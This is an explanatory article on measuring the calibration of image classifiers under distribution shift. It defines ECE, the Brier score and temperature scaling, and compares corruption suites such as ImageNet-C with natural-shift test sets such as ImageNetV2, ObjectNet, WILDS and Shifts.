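# Synthetic image corruptions versus natural distribution shifts as tests of calibration

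## Calibration and how it is measured when the data change

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as breeds of dog or grades of a disease. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which output a confidence between 0 and 1 along with the class. People read this confidence as the probability that the answer is right. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct. A model can be calibrated without being very accurate, for example if it is right 60% of the time and always outputs 0.6. A model that is right 90% of the time is more accurate, but it is not calibrated if it always outputs 0.99.

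A model's calibration can get worse when the images change, even if the model stays the same. Researchers usually test for this with a corruption suite, a set of ordinary test photographs to which software has applied noise, blur and similar damage at graded strengths. Deployed systems mostly encounter natural shift, which means differences in how, where or when people took the pictures. Conclusions about calibration drawn from corrupted images may not all hold under natural shift, so each kind of conclusion needs to be checked separately. For example, the finding that calibration gets worse might carry over even if a ranking of methods does not.

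### The definition

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote down the definition on which most later work relies. Let $Y$ be the true class of a picture, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

A classifier is calibrated in this sense if, among all predictions with a given confidence, the share that are correct equals that confidence. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call this top-label calibration because it concerns only the class with the highest probability. Full calibration would require the same of the whole list of class probabilities.

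Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, call the condition above "confidence calibration" and reserve "top-label calibration" for a stricter one, which must hold separately for each predicted class. Their example has two equally common types of patient. The model predicts disease 1 for type a and disease 2 for type b, both with confidence 0.6. It is right for 20% of type a patients and all type b patients. Confidence calibration holds exactly because the average accuracy is 60%, but 0.6 is far from the model's accuracy on either type.

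The same example shows why a calibrated model can be miscalibrated on new data. The probability in the definition is taken over a population of pictures, so a model is calibrated only with respect to a particular population. If this model is used in a clinic where 80% of the patients are type a, it still outputs 0.6 for everyone, but its accuracy is now 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.36. The mix of patient types has changed, while the model and the link between patient and disease have stayed the same.

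### Putting a number on it

In a finite test set hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence, so nobody can check the definition value by value. Researchers group the predictions instead. They sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, and compute for each bin the accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the mean confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the differences:

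$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here is an invented test set of 100 predictions, sorted into three bins of equal width.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Absolute difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
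| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.15. With all 100 predictions in a single bin it would be 0.11, so the ECE depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. ECE estimates are also statistically biased.

Unlike ECE, the confidence gap shows the direction of the error. It is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set. In the invented example it is 0.66 − 0.55 = +0.11, which means the model is overconfident overall. The gap is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) use a signed ECE that equals accuracy minus confidence, so the example scores −0.11 and positive values mean underconfidence.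 They report that cancellation rarely matters in practice, since most models err in one direction on nearly all predictions.

When a change in the data makes images harder to classify, accuracy falls, usually by more than confidence does. This raises the ECE of an overconfident model but can lower the ECE of a model that starts out underconfident, as *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports for several recent networks. A lower ECE on shifted data may therefore mean only that the model's accuracy has fallen closer to its confidence.

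ECE has another weakness. Suppose a model ignores the picture and always outputs how common each class is. On data with those class frequencies it is perfectly calibrated and quite useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large comparison of methods under shift, therefore report two further measures beside ECE. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, averaged over the test set. For one picture $x$ with true class $y$ and $K$ possible classes it is

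$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p(k \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\bigr)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. (Some authors leave out the division by $K$, which makes every score $K$ times as large.) The other measure is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. Papers mostly report it with a minus sign, as negative log-likelihood, so that lower is better for both measures.

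Suppose a hypothetical model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes. If the first class is the true one, the Brier score is 0.047 and the negative log-likelihood is 0.36. If the third class is the true one, the scores are 0.45 and 2.30. The negative log-likelihood has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it, whereas the Brier score is bounded.

Both are proper scoring rules: on average, a forecaster gets the best possible score only by giving the true probabilities. The model that ignores the picture gains nothing from them. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a recent work on recalibrating language models that grade other models' answers, makes *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026)

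 a case in point, with Brier score and log-likelihood as the main measures and ECE as a secondary one. The price is that both scores mix calibration with accuracy. When pictures get harder, a model's Brier score gets worse even if its confidence falls exactly in step with its accuracy.

### Temperature scaling and deep ensembles

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained model's confidences without retraining it. A network computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates them and divides each result by the total. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number $T$ before softmax. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a top confidence of 0.67 at $T = 1$ and 0.51 at $T = 2$. A value above 1 lowers confidence, which suits an overconfident model, and a value below 1 raises it. One chooses the $T$ that gives the best log-likelihood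 on held-out labelled pictures. Scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it cut the ECE of a 152-layer network from 0.055 to 0.019. However, they assumed that the held-out and test pictures come from the same distribution, which is false by definition under shift.

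A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, each trained separately on the full training set from a different random starting point. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* and recommended five networks. Ovadia and colleagues tried up to 50 and found that five gave most of the benefit. The networks tend to give similar answers on familiar pictures and different ones on unfamiliar pictures, where averaging flattens the probabilities. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, which helps when the members are overconfident but can hurt when they are already underconfident. Unlike temperature scaling, an ensemble can change the predicted class and often improves accuracy, but it takes several times as much computation to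 train and run as a single model.

### Three ways in which the data can change

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, separate three simple kinds of shift using $P(x)$, how common each kind of picture is; $P(y)$, how common each class is; and $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given the picture.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same, as in the clinic with more type a patients. A model that had learned $P(y \mid x)$ exactly would stay calibrated, but real models only approximate it, and least well where training pictures were scarce. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) measures calibration in such a case, where the classes stay fixed but the test pictures show subtypes absent from training. After temperature scaling on the familiar subtypes of one nature-photograph dataset, the ECE was 0.014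 on those subtypes and 0.083 on the new ones.

In label shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$, the appearance of each class, stays the same. Suppose half of the training scans show a disease, and some feature is four times as common in diseased scans as in healthy ones. A scan with the feature then has a disease probability of 0.8. In a screening programme where one person in ten has the disease, that probability falls to 0.31, so a model that still outputs 0.8 is badly overconfident.

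The third kind, which Kouw and Loog call concept shift, is a change in the labelling rule $P(y \mid x)$ while $P(x)$ stays the same. In their example, a prognosis model is built to predict "complications" in flu patients, and doctors later begin to count more conditions as complications. Correcting for this kind of change requires new labels.

Ovadia and colleagues treat software corruptions as covariate shift, since blurring a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, add the condition that the class must remain recoverable from the damaged picture. Natural shifts seldom change only one thing. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe a prostate cancer model trained on scans of mostly younger patients from a high-resolution research scanner, then used in clinics with weaker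 scanners and older patients, so that image quality and anatomy both change. How common the disease is and how doctors label it may also differ between hospitals.

### Systems that abstain when unsure

Many proposed uses of classifiers depend on a simple rule: accept the prediction if its confidence is at least some threshold $\tau$, and otherwise pass the case to a person. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces the idea back to Chow's "reject option" and cites a mammography system in which the model handles the confident cases and radiologists read the rest. Two numbers describe such a rule, and *GLiDE* (2026) gives the standard formulas. Coverage is the share of cases that the system accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among them:

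$$\text{Risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of wrong predictions with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{number of predictions with confidence} \ge \tau}.$$

If the model is calibrated, the expected risk is at most $1 - \tau$, so a hospital that can tolerate a 5% error rate can set the threshold at 0.95. Without calibration, the threshold does not guarantee this limit. In the invented table above, a threshold of 0.67 accepts half of the cases. Their mean confidence is 0.90, so the error rate would be 10% if the model were calibrated, but the actual rate is 30%.

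*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) tests models that examine retina scans for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A model issues its diagnosis without review if its uncertainty is low enough, and an expert examines the other scans. The training set holds 35,126 scans from the United States. The shifted test set holds 2,929 scans from India, taken from a different patient population with different equipment, and these have more noise and visible artefacts. If the model's accuracy drops on these scans but its confidence does not, it can miss the disease in patients whose scans no doctor reviews.

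Such a system also needs to rank its wrong predictions as more uncertain than its right ones. Band and colleagues also score models by referring a fixed share of the scans, the most uncertain ones, to the expert. That score depends only on the ranking, so a model can do well on it with poor calibration. How well a fixed threshold works depends on the confidence values themselves, and a hospital has to choose the threshold before the new scans arrive.

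Abstention has failed in this way in experiments. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained image models on satellite pictures with simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, the models still accepted nearly every picture, although their mean accuracy was 0.15. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) examined selective prediction on small photographs corrupted by software and under a natural shift, in which tissue images for cancer detection came from a different hospital than the training images. As the shift grew, accuracy on the accepted cases fell further below what abstaining on the right pictures could have achieved.

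## How corruption suites and natural test sets are built

A corruption suite consists of damaged copies of the pictures in an existing test set. The damage doesn't change a picture's subject or label, or the class frequencies of the whole set. Any of these can differ in a natural test set, because its pictures are newly collected.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced both suites in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, 50 for each of its 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 types of corruption from four families and gave each type five severities. They applied all 75 combinations to every photograph, producing 3.75 million images. They also supplied one extra type per family for researchers who need corrupted images while developing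 a method.

| Family | Types in the main suite | What they imitate | Extra type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing towards the object | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changes in daylight | spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
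| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | lighting conditions, stretched image regions, enlarged low-resolution images, lossy compression | saturation (edited colours) |

CIFAR-10-C applies the same kinds of corruption to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. In the official release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the first 10,000 images in the file for each corruption type have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5. All corruption types share one label file because a corrupted image keeps the label of the original, even when little of the image is left. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that their corruptions range "from negligible to pulverizing", so some images at severity 5 may not meet Lehmann and colleagues' condition that the class must remain recoverable.

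Reusing the same pictures keeps the class frequencies fixed, which rules out label shift, and lets a researcher compare a model's confidence on a photograph with its confidence on the damaged copy. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* describes corrupting its own test images, rather than downloading ImageNet-C, so that image quality is the only difference between the clean and corrupted sets.

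Someone who fits a temperature on clean validation photographs and then tests on damaged copies of them has used the same pictures twice. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), a work on prediction sets with guaranteed error rates, notes this overlap and its effect on how large the fitting and test sets can be. The 3.75 million corrupted images also carry less statistical weight than 3.75 million separate photographs would, since they show only 50,000 scenes.

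The ImageNet-C files themselves can differ between studies. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the dataset as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. In their notes on the code, which Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* reproduces, they strongly recommend using the saved files rather than rerunning the corruption functions, because the functions involve randomness. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, offers a version that users generate themselves with the randomness fixed. The first release of that version lacked some corruption types, and a later one corrected the order of cropping and resizing.

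### One photograph through one corruption

Suppose the original is a photograph of a dog, 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the picture consists of 150,528 numbers. YAMLE, a software library that adapts the original ImageNet-C code, adds Gaussian noise in four steps. It divides each number by 255, adds a random amount, cuts off anything below 0 or above 1, and multiplies by 255 again. For one number $x$ this is

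$$x' = 255 \cdot \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{x}{255} + c\,z,\; 0,\; 1\right),$$

where $z$ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution for every number in the picture and $c$ depends only on the severity.

A draw of $z = 1.2$ raises a mid-grey value of 128 to 152 at severity 1 ($c = 0.08$), 183 at severity 3, and 244 at severity 5 ($c = 0.38$). Neighbouring values get different draws, so the dog's smooth coat turns into coloured grain. Bright areas also lose detail permanently, because at severity 5 about 40% of the values that started at 230 end up at exactly 255. The image keeps its original breed label.

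The contrast corruption moves every pixel towards the average colour of the picture. Fog adds a random cloud pattern, and frost blends in part of a real photograph of ice crystals. For each of these, the severity number selects a row of settings that the designers fixed in advance. The settings also depend on the size of the picture, as these values from the YAMLE code show.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
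|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise $c$, ImageNet size | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian noise $c$, CIFAR size | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| JPEG quality, ImageNet size | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| JPEG quality, CIFAR size | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |
| Share of contrast kept, ImageNet size | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Share of contrast kept, CIFAR size | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

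The strongest noise for CIFAR-sized images is weaker than the second level for ImageNet-sized ones, and the harshest JPEG setting for CIFAR is milder than the mildest for ImageNet. This is reasonable because small images have less detail to lose, but it means that "severity 5" refers to different amounts of damage in the two suites.

The same severity level can also differ in difficulty between corruption types within one suite. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) combines four ImageNet-C corruptions with six new ones, which imitate faults such as lost scan lines. It sets severity levels for the new types using measures of image similarity, but at severity 5 the new types are often harsher than the old ones. The paper concludes that severities are comparable only within a type. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* avoids the problem by choosing, for each corruption, the severity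 at which a model loses a set amount of accuracy.

### Averaging, and why studies count 15, 16 or 19 types

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the suite to measure accuracy, and their summary score allows for unequal difficulty. For each corruption type $c$ they add up a model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as the yardstick:

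$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error is the mean of the 15 results. ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, scores 76.7% overall, with 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted glass blur. The three noise types together make up 20% of the score, and each of the other families makes up 27%. These weights come from the number of types in each family, and nobody measured how often each kind of damage occurs in practice.

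Calibration studies have no equally standard summary. Some average the ECE over corruption types and severities, while Ovadia and colleagues show the spread. For an ordinary ResNet-50, their median ECE over all the corrupted versions of ImageNet was 0.102, with the middle half of the values between 0.057 and 0.164. *TrustMix* (2026), which proposes a recalibration method, tests only at severity 5. A result "on ImageNet-C" can therefore describe a model's average calibration across types and severities, how much its calibration varies, or its calibration under the heaviest corruption.

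Studies also differ in how many corruption types they use. The main suite has 15, and four extra types bring the total to 19, which the TensorFlow catalogue writes as "15 + 4". Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the extras for validation, because a researcher who tunes a method on the main 15 types and then tests on those types will overestimate its robustness. A Python corruption package on PyPI marks the last four of its 19 functions as validation functions. Many studies, including the one by Hekler and colleagues, use all 19 types for testing instead.

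Ovadia and colleagues report 16 corruption types. One is Gaussian blur, which is among the extras, so they did not simply use the main suite. In a later article on the same experiments, two of Ovadia's co-authors, Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, describe ImageNet-C itself as having 16 corruptions. Google Research's published code for the project accepts 17 names, including all four extras but neither motion blur nor snow, so it does not show which 16 they used. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021), which compares its recalibration method with theirs, also gives the number as 16.

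An average over 19 corruption types is not directly comparable with an average over 15, even for the same model. Models within one study can be compared if they are all tested on the same types. But if a method was tuned on the four extra types, including them in the test gives it an advantage.

### Natural test sets for ImageNet models

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test set uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images specifically to test robustness. Five widely used test sets for ImageNet models are natural by this definition, although their makers chose the images in very different ways.

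ImageNetV2 is an attempt to repeat the process that produced the ImageNet test set. Benjamin Recht and colleagues gathered new photographs from Flickr, which had also supplied much of ImageNet, and paid workers to check whether each one showed the intended class. They released three versions, each with 10,000 images, ten per class. The versions differ in how many workers had to agree on an image. One matches the estimated agreement in the original test set, and the other two contain images with higher agreement. The shift comes from small, unintended differences in how the images were collected. Taori and colleagues found that all 78 standard models they compared were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, and that accuracy on the original set predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly.

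ObjectNet's makers introduced the shift deliberately. They paid workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The photographs include chairs lying on their sides and pans on beds. ObjectNet has about 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, but researchers can score an ordinary ImageNet model only on the 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 29 shifted test sets, lists ObjectNet with all 313 classes but with 18,574 images, the number in the 113 shared classes. Ali Borji later pointed to possible errors in ObjectNet's labels but, as Taori and colleagues note, found that most models still lose a substantial amount of accuracy after allowing for them.

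ImageNet-R (for "renditions") has 30,000 images in 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos, toys and scenes from video games. For ImageNet-Sketch, which is limited to sketches, Haohan Wang and colleagues searched the web for images of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and removed irrelevant results by hand. Where too few sketches remained for a class, they added flipped and rotated copies, so a small part of this natural test set is synthetically altered. Yu and colleagues count 50,889 images in the set, or about 50 per class.

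ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs in 200 classes, selected from those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The labelled photographs came from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, the wildlife site iNaturalist and elsewhere. Although the photographs are unaltered, selecting for the model's errors makes them unrepresentative of those sources.

When a test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, a fair comparison needs a clean test set with the same classes. Taori and colleagues compare accuracy on ImageNet-A with accuracy on ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes, and they do the same for the 113 ObjectNet classes. Using a subset of classes can also affect the ECE, because it changes which class probabilities go into a model's confidence.

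CIFAR-10 has fewer natural test sets. Yu and colleagues include CIFAR-10.1, in versions of 2,021 and 2,000 images, and CIFAR-10.2, with 2,000. Both are newly collected test sets in the manner of ImageNetV2. ECE estimates on such small sets are much noisier than on the 50,000 images of a single CIFAR-10-C corruption type. Yu and colleagues also list two larger sets, CINIC-10 with 70,000 test images and STL-10 with 7,200.

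### The WILDS image tasks

The sets above test models trained on ImageNet or CIFAR. WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, supplies both training and test data for a range of practical problems. They split each dataset by the recorded source of its data, such as the hospital or camera, and kept some sources for testing. Of the six tasks that use images, five require a single answer per image, and the sixth, GlobalWheat, requires a model to locate wheat heads in photographs of fields.

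- **iWildCam** asks which of 182 categories of animal, including "no animal", appears in a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera. The 42,791 test photographs come from cameras that supplied no training pictures. Background, lighting and vegetation change with the camera, and so do the animals that pass by.
- **FMoW** asks for the type of building or land use in a satellite image, out of 62 types. The test images are from later years than the training images, and the evaluation also looks at each region of the world separately.
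- **Camelyon17** asks whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains tumour. The 85,054 test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training patches, which may stain and scan its slides differently.
- **RxRx1** asks which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, judging from a microscope image. Laboratories run such experiments in batches, and small differences in conditions affect every image in a batch. The test batches are new.
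- **PovertyMap** asks for the average wealth of the households in an area of Africa, from satellite images. The test areas lie in countries that are absent from the training data.

PovertyMap differs from the other four because its label is a continuous number. There is no predicted class to mark right or wrong, so the ECE from the previous section does not apply. A study that reports calibration "on WILDS" must leave PovertyMap out or use a different measure for it.

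Shifts to new hospitals and new cameras resemble deployment more closely than origami or sideways chairs do, because real systems encounter them. But the mix of classes may change along with the images. A camera in a dry area records different species from one in a rainforest, which combines covariate shift with label shift. Camelyon17 has roughly equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so it omits the change in disease frequency that would often accompany a change of hospital.

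### The Shifts datasets and their retention curves

None of the three parts of the original Shifts dataset involves classifying photographs, although studies of uncertainty often cite Shifts beside WILDS as evidence from real data. Andrey Malinin and colleagues released the dataset in 2021, and *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) describes its parts. The first consists of weather tables, from which a model predicts, for example, the temperature at a given place and time. The second is machine translation. The third comes from self-driving cars, where a model uses a map of the road and the recorded positions of surrounding road users to predict how a vehicle will move.

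The later release, Shifts 2.0, added two tasks, of which only the first bears directly on calibration in images. In the first, a model uses magnetic resonance scans from several medical centres to mark areas of the brain damaged by multiple sclerosis. It labels every small volume of the scan instead of giving the whole image one class. In the second, a model uses tables of speed, wind, waves and similar readings to estimate the engine power a cargo ship needs.

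Most of these tasks have no classes, so Shifts uses retention curves instead of ECE. These are closely related to the referral score that Band and colleagues apply to retina scans. The evaluator sorts all predictions from most to least certain. For each fraction between 0 and 1, the evaluator keeps that fraction of the predictions, starting with the most certain, and replaces the rest with the correct answers, as if an expert had supplied them. The curve plots the average error over the whole test set against the fraction kept.

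Suppose a model makes four temperature forecasts, with squared errors of 1, 1, 4 and 10. Forecasts are kept in order from least to most uncertain, and discarded ones count as zero error in the average over all four. If the model's stated uncertainty rises in the order listed, the average error is 0.25 with one forecast kept, 0.5 with two, 1.5 with three and 4 with all four. If its uncertainty rises in the reverse order, the averages are 2.5, 3.5, 3.75 and 4. When the averages are plotted against the fraction of forecasts kept, the area under the curve is 1.06 for the first ordering and 2.94 for the second. Shifts calls this area R-AUC, and lower is better.

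A second curve counts predictions as acceptable if their error is below a chosen limit. At each retention fraction, it plots the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of kept predictions that are acceptable and the share of acceptable predictions that are kept. Shifts reports the area under this curve as F1-AUC and its height at 95% retention as F1@95, and higher is better for both. If the limit in the example is a squared error of 2, the well-ordered model gets a perfect F1 score of 1 when it keeps two forecasts, and the badly ordered model gets 0.

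Like the referral score, retention curves do not measure calibration. Multiplying the uncertainties of all four forecasts by ten would leave both curves unchanged. The area also shrinks when a model makes smaller errors, so a method with a lower R-AUC may have more accurate predictions, a better ordering by uncertainty, or both.

Lakara and colleagues also scored the weather models on a calibration error for numerical predictions. This measure groups forecasts by the variance the model predicted, then compares the typical size of the errors in each group with the size that variance implies. An ensemble of ten decision-tree models had a calibration error of 1.08, compared with 3.55 for a single model. The ensemble also had a lower R-AUC, so it did better on both measures. These results come from tabular weather data, so they do not show that an ensemble of image classifiers would be better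 calibrated at a new hospital.

### Where synthetic ends and natural begins

The word "natural" has no fixed meaning in this literature. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* calls Gaussian noise, motion blur, JPEG compression and fog from ImageNet-C "natural corruptions" to distinguish them from its own additions. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* uses the phrase "common real-world corruptions". Both terms describe the faults that the software imitates. Taori and colleagues classify the images themselves, and by their rule all of these corruptions are synthetic.

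That rule is clear, but it can separate pictures that look alike. Taori and colleagues test models on a version of ImageNet that software has repainted in the style of artworks, and they class it as synthetic. A real painting of a dog in ImageNet-R would count as natural, although both pictures replace the texture of fur with brushstrokes. The distinction still has some substance, because the painter also changed the outline, pose and background, which the software mostly leaves alone.

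ImageNet-R labels a plush toy or a tattoo of a lion as a lion, but whether it should count as one depends on what the classifier is for. Someone who runs wildlife cameras would want the opposite. The set tests whether a model recognises a class across media, which few deployed photograph classifiers need to do. ImageNet-Sketch has the same limitation.

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so that network does badly on it by construction. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet performed close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rose steeply among better models. Cameras and hospitals do not select images by one network's errors. Hekler and colleagues nonetheless class ImageNet-A as "real-world" shift, together with ImageNetV2, which is close to a fresh sample of ImageNet.

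The choice of test images can depend on the model being tested. For two sets of video frames, Taori and colleagues look at up to 20 neighbouring frames that seem nearly identical to people, and score each model on the frame where it performs worst. All the frames are unmodified, but two models may be scored on different images.

"Natural shift" can mean a repeat of the original data collection, a new place or device, a different artistic medium, or images chosen because a model failed on them. The table shows how each test set differs from its clean counterpart. "Paired" means that every test image has an undamaged original.

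| Test set | Source of shift | Class mix | Paired | Severity scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | software damage | same as ImageNet validation set | yes | 1 to 5 |
| CIFAR-10-C | software damage | same as CIFAR-10 test set | yes | 1 to 5 |
| ImageNetV2 | repeated collection | 1,000 classes, ten images each | no | none |
| ImageNet-R | artistic medium | 200 classes, uneven | no | none |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches instead of photographs | 1,000 classes, about 50 images each | no | none |
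| ImageNet-A | selection by one model's errors | 200 classes, uneven | no | none |
| ObjectNet | room, rotation and viewpoint | 313 classes, 113 shared with ImageNet | no | none |
| iWildCam | new cameras | 182 classes, mix varies by camera | no | none |
| FMoW | later years, world region | 62 classes, mix varies | no | none |
| Camelyon17 | new hospital | two classes, roughly equal | no | none |
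| RxRx1 | new laboratory batches | 1,139 classes, similar in each batch | no | none |
| PovertyMap | new countries | no classes, a wealth value | no | none |
| Shifts, weather | later dates, other climates | no classes in the temperature task | no | none |
| Shifts, translation | more informal text | no classes, whole sentences | no | none |
| Shifts, vehicle motion | new cities, seasons and weather | no classes, future paths | no | none |
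| Shifts 2.0, brain scans | new medical centres and scanners | two classes for each small volume | no | none |
| Shifts 2.0, cargo ships | changed operating conditions | no classes, a power value | no | none |

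## What it means for a calibration result to carry over

Suppose a researcher tests five methods on ImageNet-C. All five are overconfident, their ECE grows with corruption severity, and an ensemble does best. Saying that this result carries over to a natural shift, such as a new hospital, could mean that the ECEs will be the same there, or only that the ensemble will still do best.

In psychological testing, validity applies to each conclusion drawn from a score rather than to the test itself, so each conclusion needs its own assumptions and evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply this principle in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, where they treat a model's error rate on new datasets separately from its rank among other models on those datasets. Conclusions about calibration need to be divided further, into six claims.

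| Claim | What has to hold | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | a model's ECE is about equal on corrupted and natural images | whether the model is calibrated well enough to use, and with what threshold |
| Same direction | the confidence gap has the same sign on both | whether to lower or raise the confidences |
| Same trend | ECE rises with the size of the shift on both | when to stop relying on the confidences and check them again |
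| Same order | both tests rank all the methods alike | which methods to shortlist |
| Same winner | the same method comes first on both | which single method to deploy |
| Added information | ECE on corrupted images predicts ECE on natural images better than clean ECE does | whether a corruption test is worth running |

### What each claim requires

A hospital that wants to limit errors needs the level. Suppose it accepts predictions with confidence of at least $\tau$, and $\tau$ lies on the edge of a bin. Miscalibration among the accepted cases can add at most the whole ECE to the error, concentrated on the accepted share of cases, so

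$$\text{Risk}(\tau) \le 1 - \tau + \frac{\text{ECE}}{\text{coverage}}.$$

If a hospital accepts only predictions with confidence of at least 0.9, and these make up half of its cases, an ECE of 0.05 limits the error rate among accepted cases to at most 0.20. If the ECE is actually 0.15, the limit is 0.40. The hospital can count how many cases it accepts without labels, but it needs labels to compute the ECE on its own patients. If it uses the ECE from a corruption suite instead, it assumes that the level of ECE carries over to those patients.

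ECE measures the size of a model's miscalibration but not its direction, so it can be the same on two datasets even if the model is overconfident on one and underconfident on the other. For example, a model might be overconfident by 0.10 on noisy images and underconfident by 0.10 on images from a clinic. A temperature above 1, which lowers confidence, would then improve calibration on the noisy images and worsen it on the clinic images.

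Whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk also determines what kind of mistake to expect. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The models separated future patients from other people about equally well, but one was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. If treatment were recommended at a predicted risk of 20% or more, the calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the other would select 206. Underestimation leads to too little treatment instead. According to *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, overestimation can make using a model worse than treating nobody when the treatment threshold is above the disease rate, and underestimation can make it worse than treating everybody when the threshold is below that rate.

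Testing whether calibration follows the same trend under synthetic and natural shifts requires a measure of shift size. Natural test sets have no severity scale, so researchers need a substitute, such as the loss of accuracy. A shared trend would justify checking confidences more often as conditions move away from the training data, even if the ECEs differed.

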